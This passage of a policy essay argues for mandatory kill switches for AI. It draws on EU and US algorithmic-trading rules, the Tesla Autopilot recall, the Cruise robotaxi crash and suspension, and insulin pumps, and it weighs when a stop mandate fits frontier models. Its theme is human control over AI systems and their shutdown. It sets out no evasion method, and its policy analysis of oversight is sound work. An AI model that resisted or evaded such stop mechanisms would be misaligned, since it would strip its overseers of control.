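Financial law already requires some of these controls. Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on exchanges. The firms' monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Compliance staff must always be able to use the kill function or reach someone who can.

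The firm also needs a policy on when to use the function and a plan for managing its remaining positions, and it must review and test these arrangements every year. The plan is important because cancelling orders does nothing about shares the firm has already bought, which were the source of Knight Capital's losses. Exchanges must have their own kill function, which they can use if a regulator suspends a firm. The answer to all four questions is yes, and the rules specify some of the times.

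The American rules are narrower. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed a preset amount or look like mistakes, and to review those controls every year. It does not specifically require a kill switch. The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed requiring kill switches in 2015 but abandoned the plan in 2020. Knight's failure came a year after the SEC's rule took effect, so a mandate does not guarantee that the control will work.

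### Driver assistance and driverless cars

An American carmaker that discovers a safety defect must tell the federal road safety agency within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. The agency can order a recall if the company refuses. But a recall rarely takes cars off the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to make sure drivers paid attention. People kept driving the cars while Tesla sent out a software update. Four months later the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

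California can do more about driverless taxis, because their operators need a permit. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is normally a safe response for a damaged car, but here it made her injuries worse.

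The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The department received the full recording on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver inside. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and in November it recalled 950 of them to correct the software. It later admitted filing a false report about the crash. The driverless service never reopened, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

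The order took effect the day officials issued it, 22 days after the crash. For half of that time, they lacked the most important evidence. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's logs would have the same problem. Since July 2026, California has also had a faster, more limited control. Emergency officials can send an electronic message marking off an area, and a driverless-car company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

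### When a mandate makes sense

Trading and driverless cars have four things in common. Harm can build up before an ordinary investigation finishes, so someone has to act sooner. Much of the harm falls on outsiders, such as pedestrians. The operator makes money by keeping the system running. Finally, the system has a safe state, so stopping it usually does less harm than leaving it on.

The fit isn't perfect, because Knight bore most of its own loss and so had a strong incentive to stop. Regulators still had grounds to intervene, because a failing broker can distort prices for everyone and may go bankrupt before paying what it owes. A mandate may still be needed even where outsiders can sue, because Kaminski observes that AI's victims, like those of pollution, often struggle to prove what caused the harm and to organise.

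| Condition | Frontier model | Hiring tool | Automated insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm fast? | Sometimes within seconds, more often over hours or days | No, it builds up over months | Yes, within hours |
| Do outsiders bear it? | Often, as Hugging Face did | Yes, job applicants | Yes, patients |
| Does the operator profit from continuing? | Yes | Yes, it saves recruiters' time | Yes, the manufacturer does |
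| Does a safe state exist? | Usually, if the developer hosts the model and customers have a fallback | Yes, people can read the applications | Yes, but it isn't "off" |

The hiring tool fails the first condition. After six months of biased decisions, stopping it in ten seconds rather than a day makes little difference. An audit is more useful, and Kaminski notes that New York City already requires audits of automated hiring systems. The employer's duty to suspend the tool after learning of a risk is also useful. Yet the EU lists hiring as high-risk, so a stop button will be compulsory for the hiring tool but not for the frontier model.

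The insulin pump meets all four conditions, but a switch that simply stopped it could kill the patient, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. The pump's safe state is to sound an alarm and return to a fixed dose that a doctor has chosen. Article 14 allows for this by requiring a halt "in a safe state", whereas SB 1047 specified only a full shutdown.

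Medical devices are also where the argument against new mandates is strongest. A separate AI kill-switch law for pumps would mostly add paperwork, because EU medical-device law already requires device makers to report deaths and serious injuries and carry out recalls. Article 73 of the AI Act therefore requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where product laws like this protect people well enough for it to limit the AI Act's requirements.

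A frontier model meets the conditions well enough to justify a mandate, at least while its developer hosts it. It meets the safe-state condition least well, because the safe state differs from customer to customer, so the mandate would need graduated steps and a duty on critical customers to keep a fallback. The trading rules are the better template because they combine a kill function with yearly tests and a plan for what is left after a shutdown. California's car rules depend on a permit that officials can suspend, and no American AI developer needs a permit to run a model. Copying those rules would mean creating one first, which is a much bigger step than requiring a working switch. Neither approach would reach downloaded copies of open-weight models.
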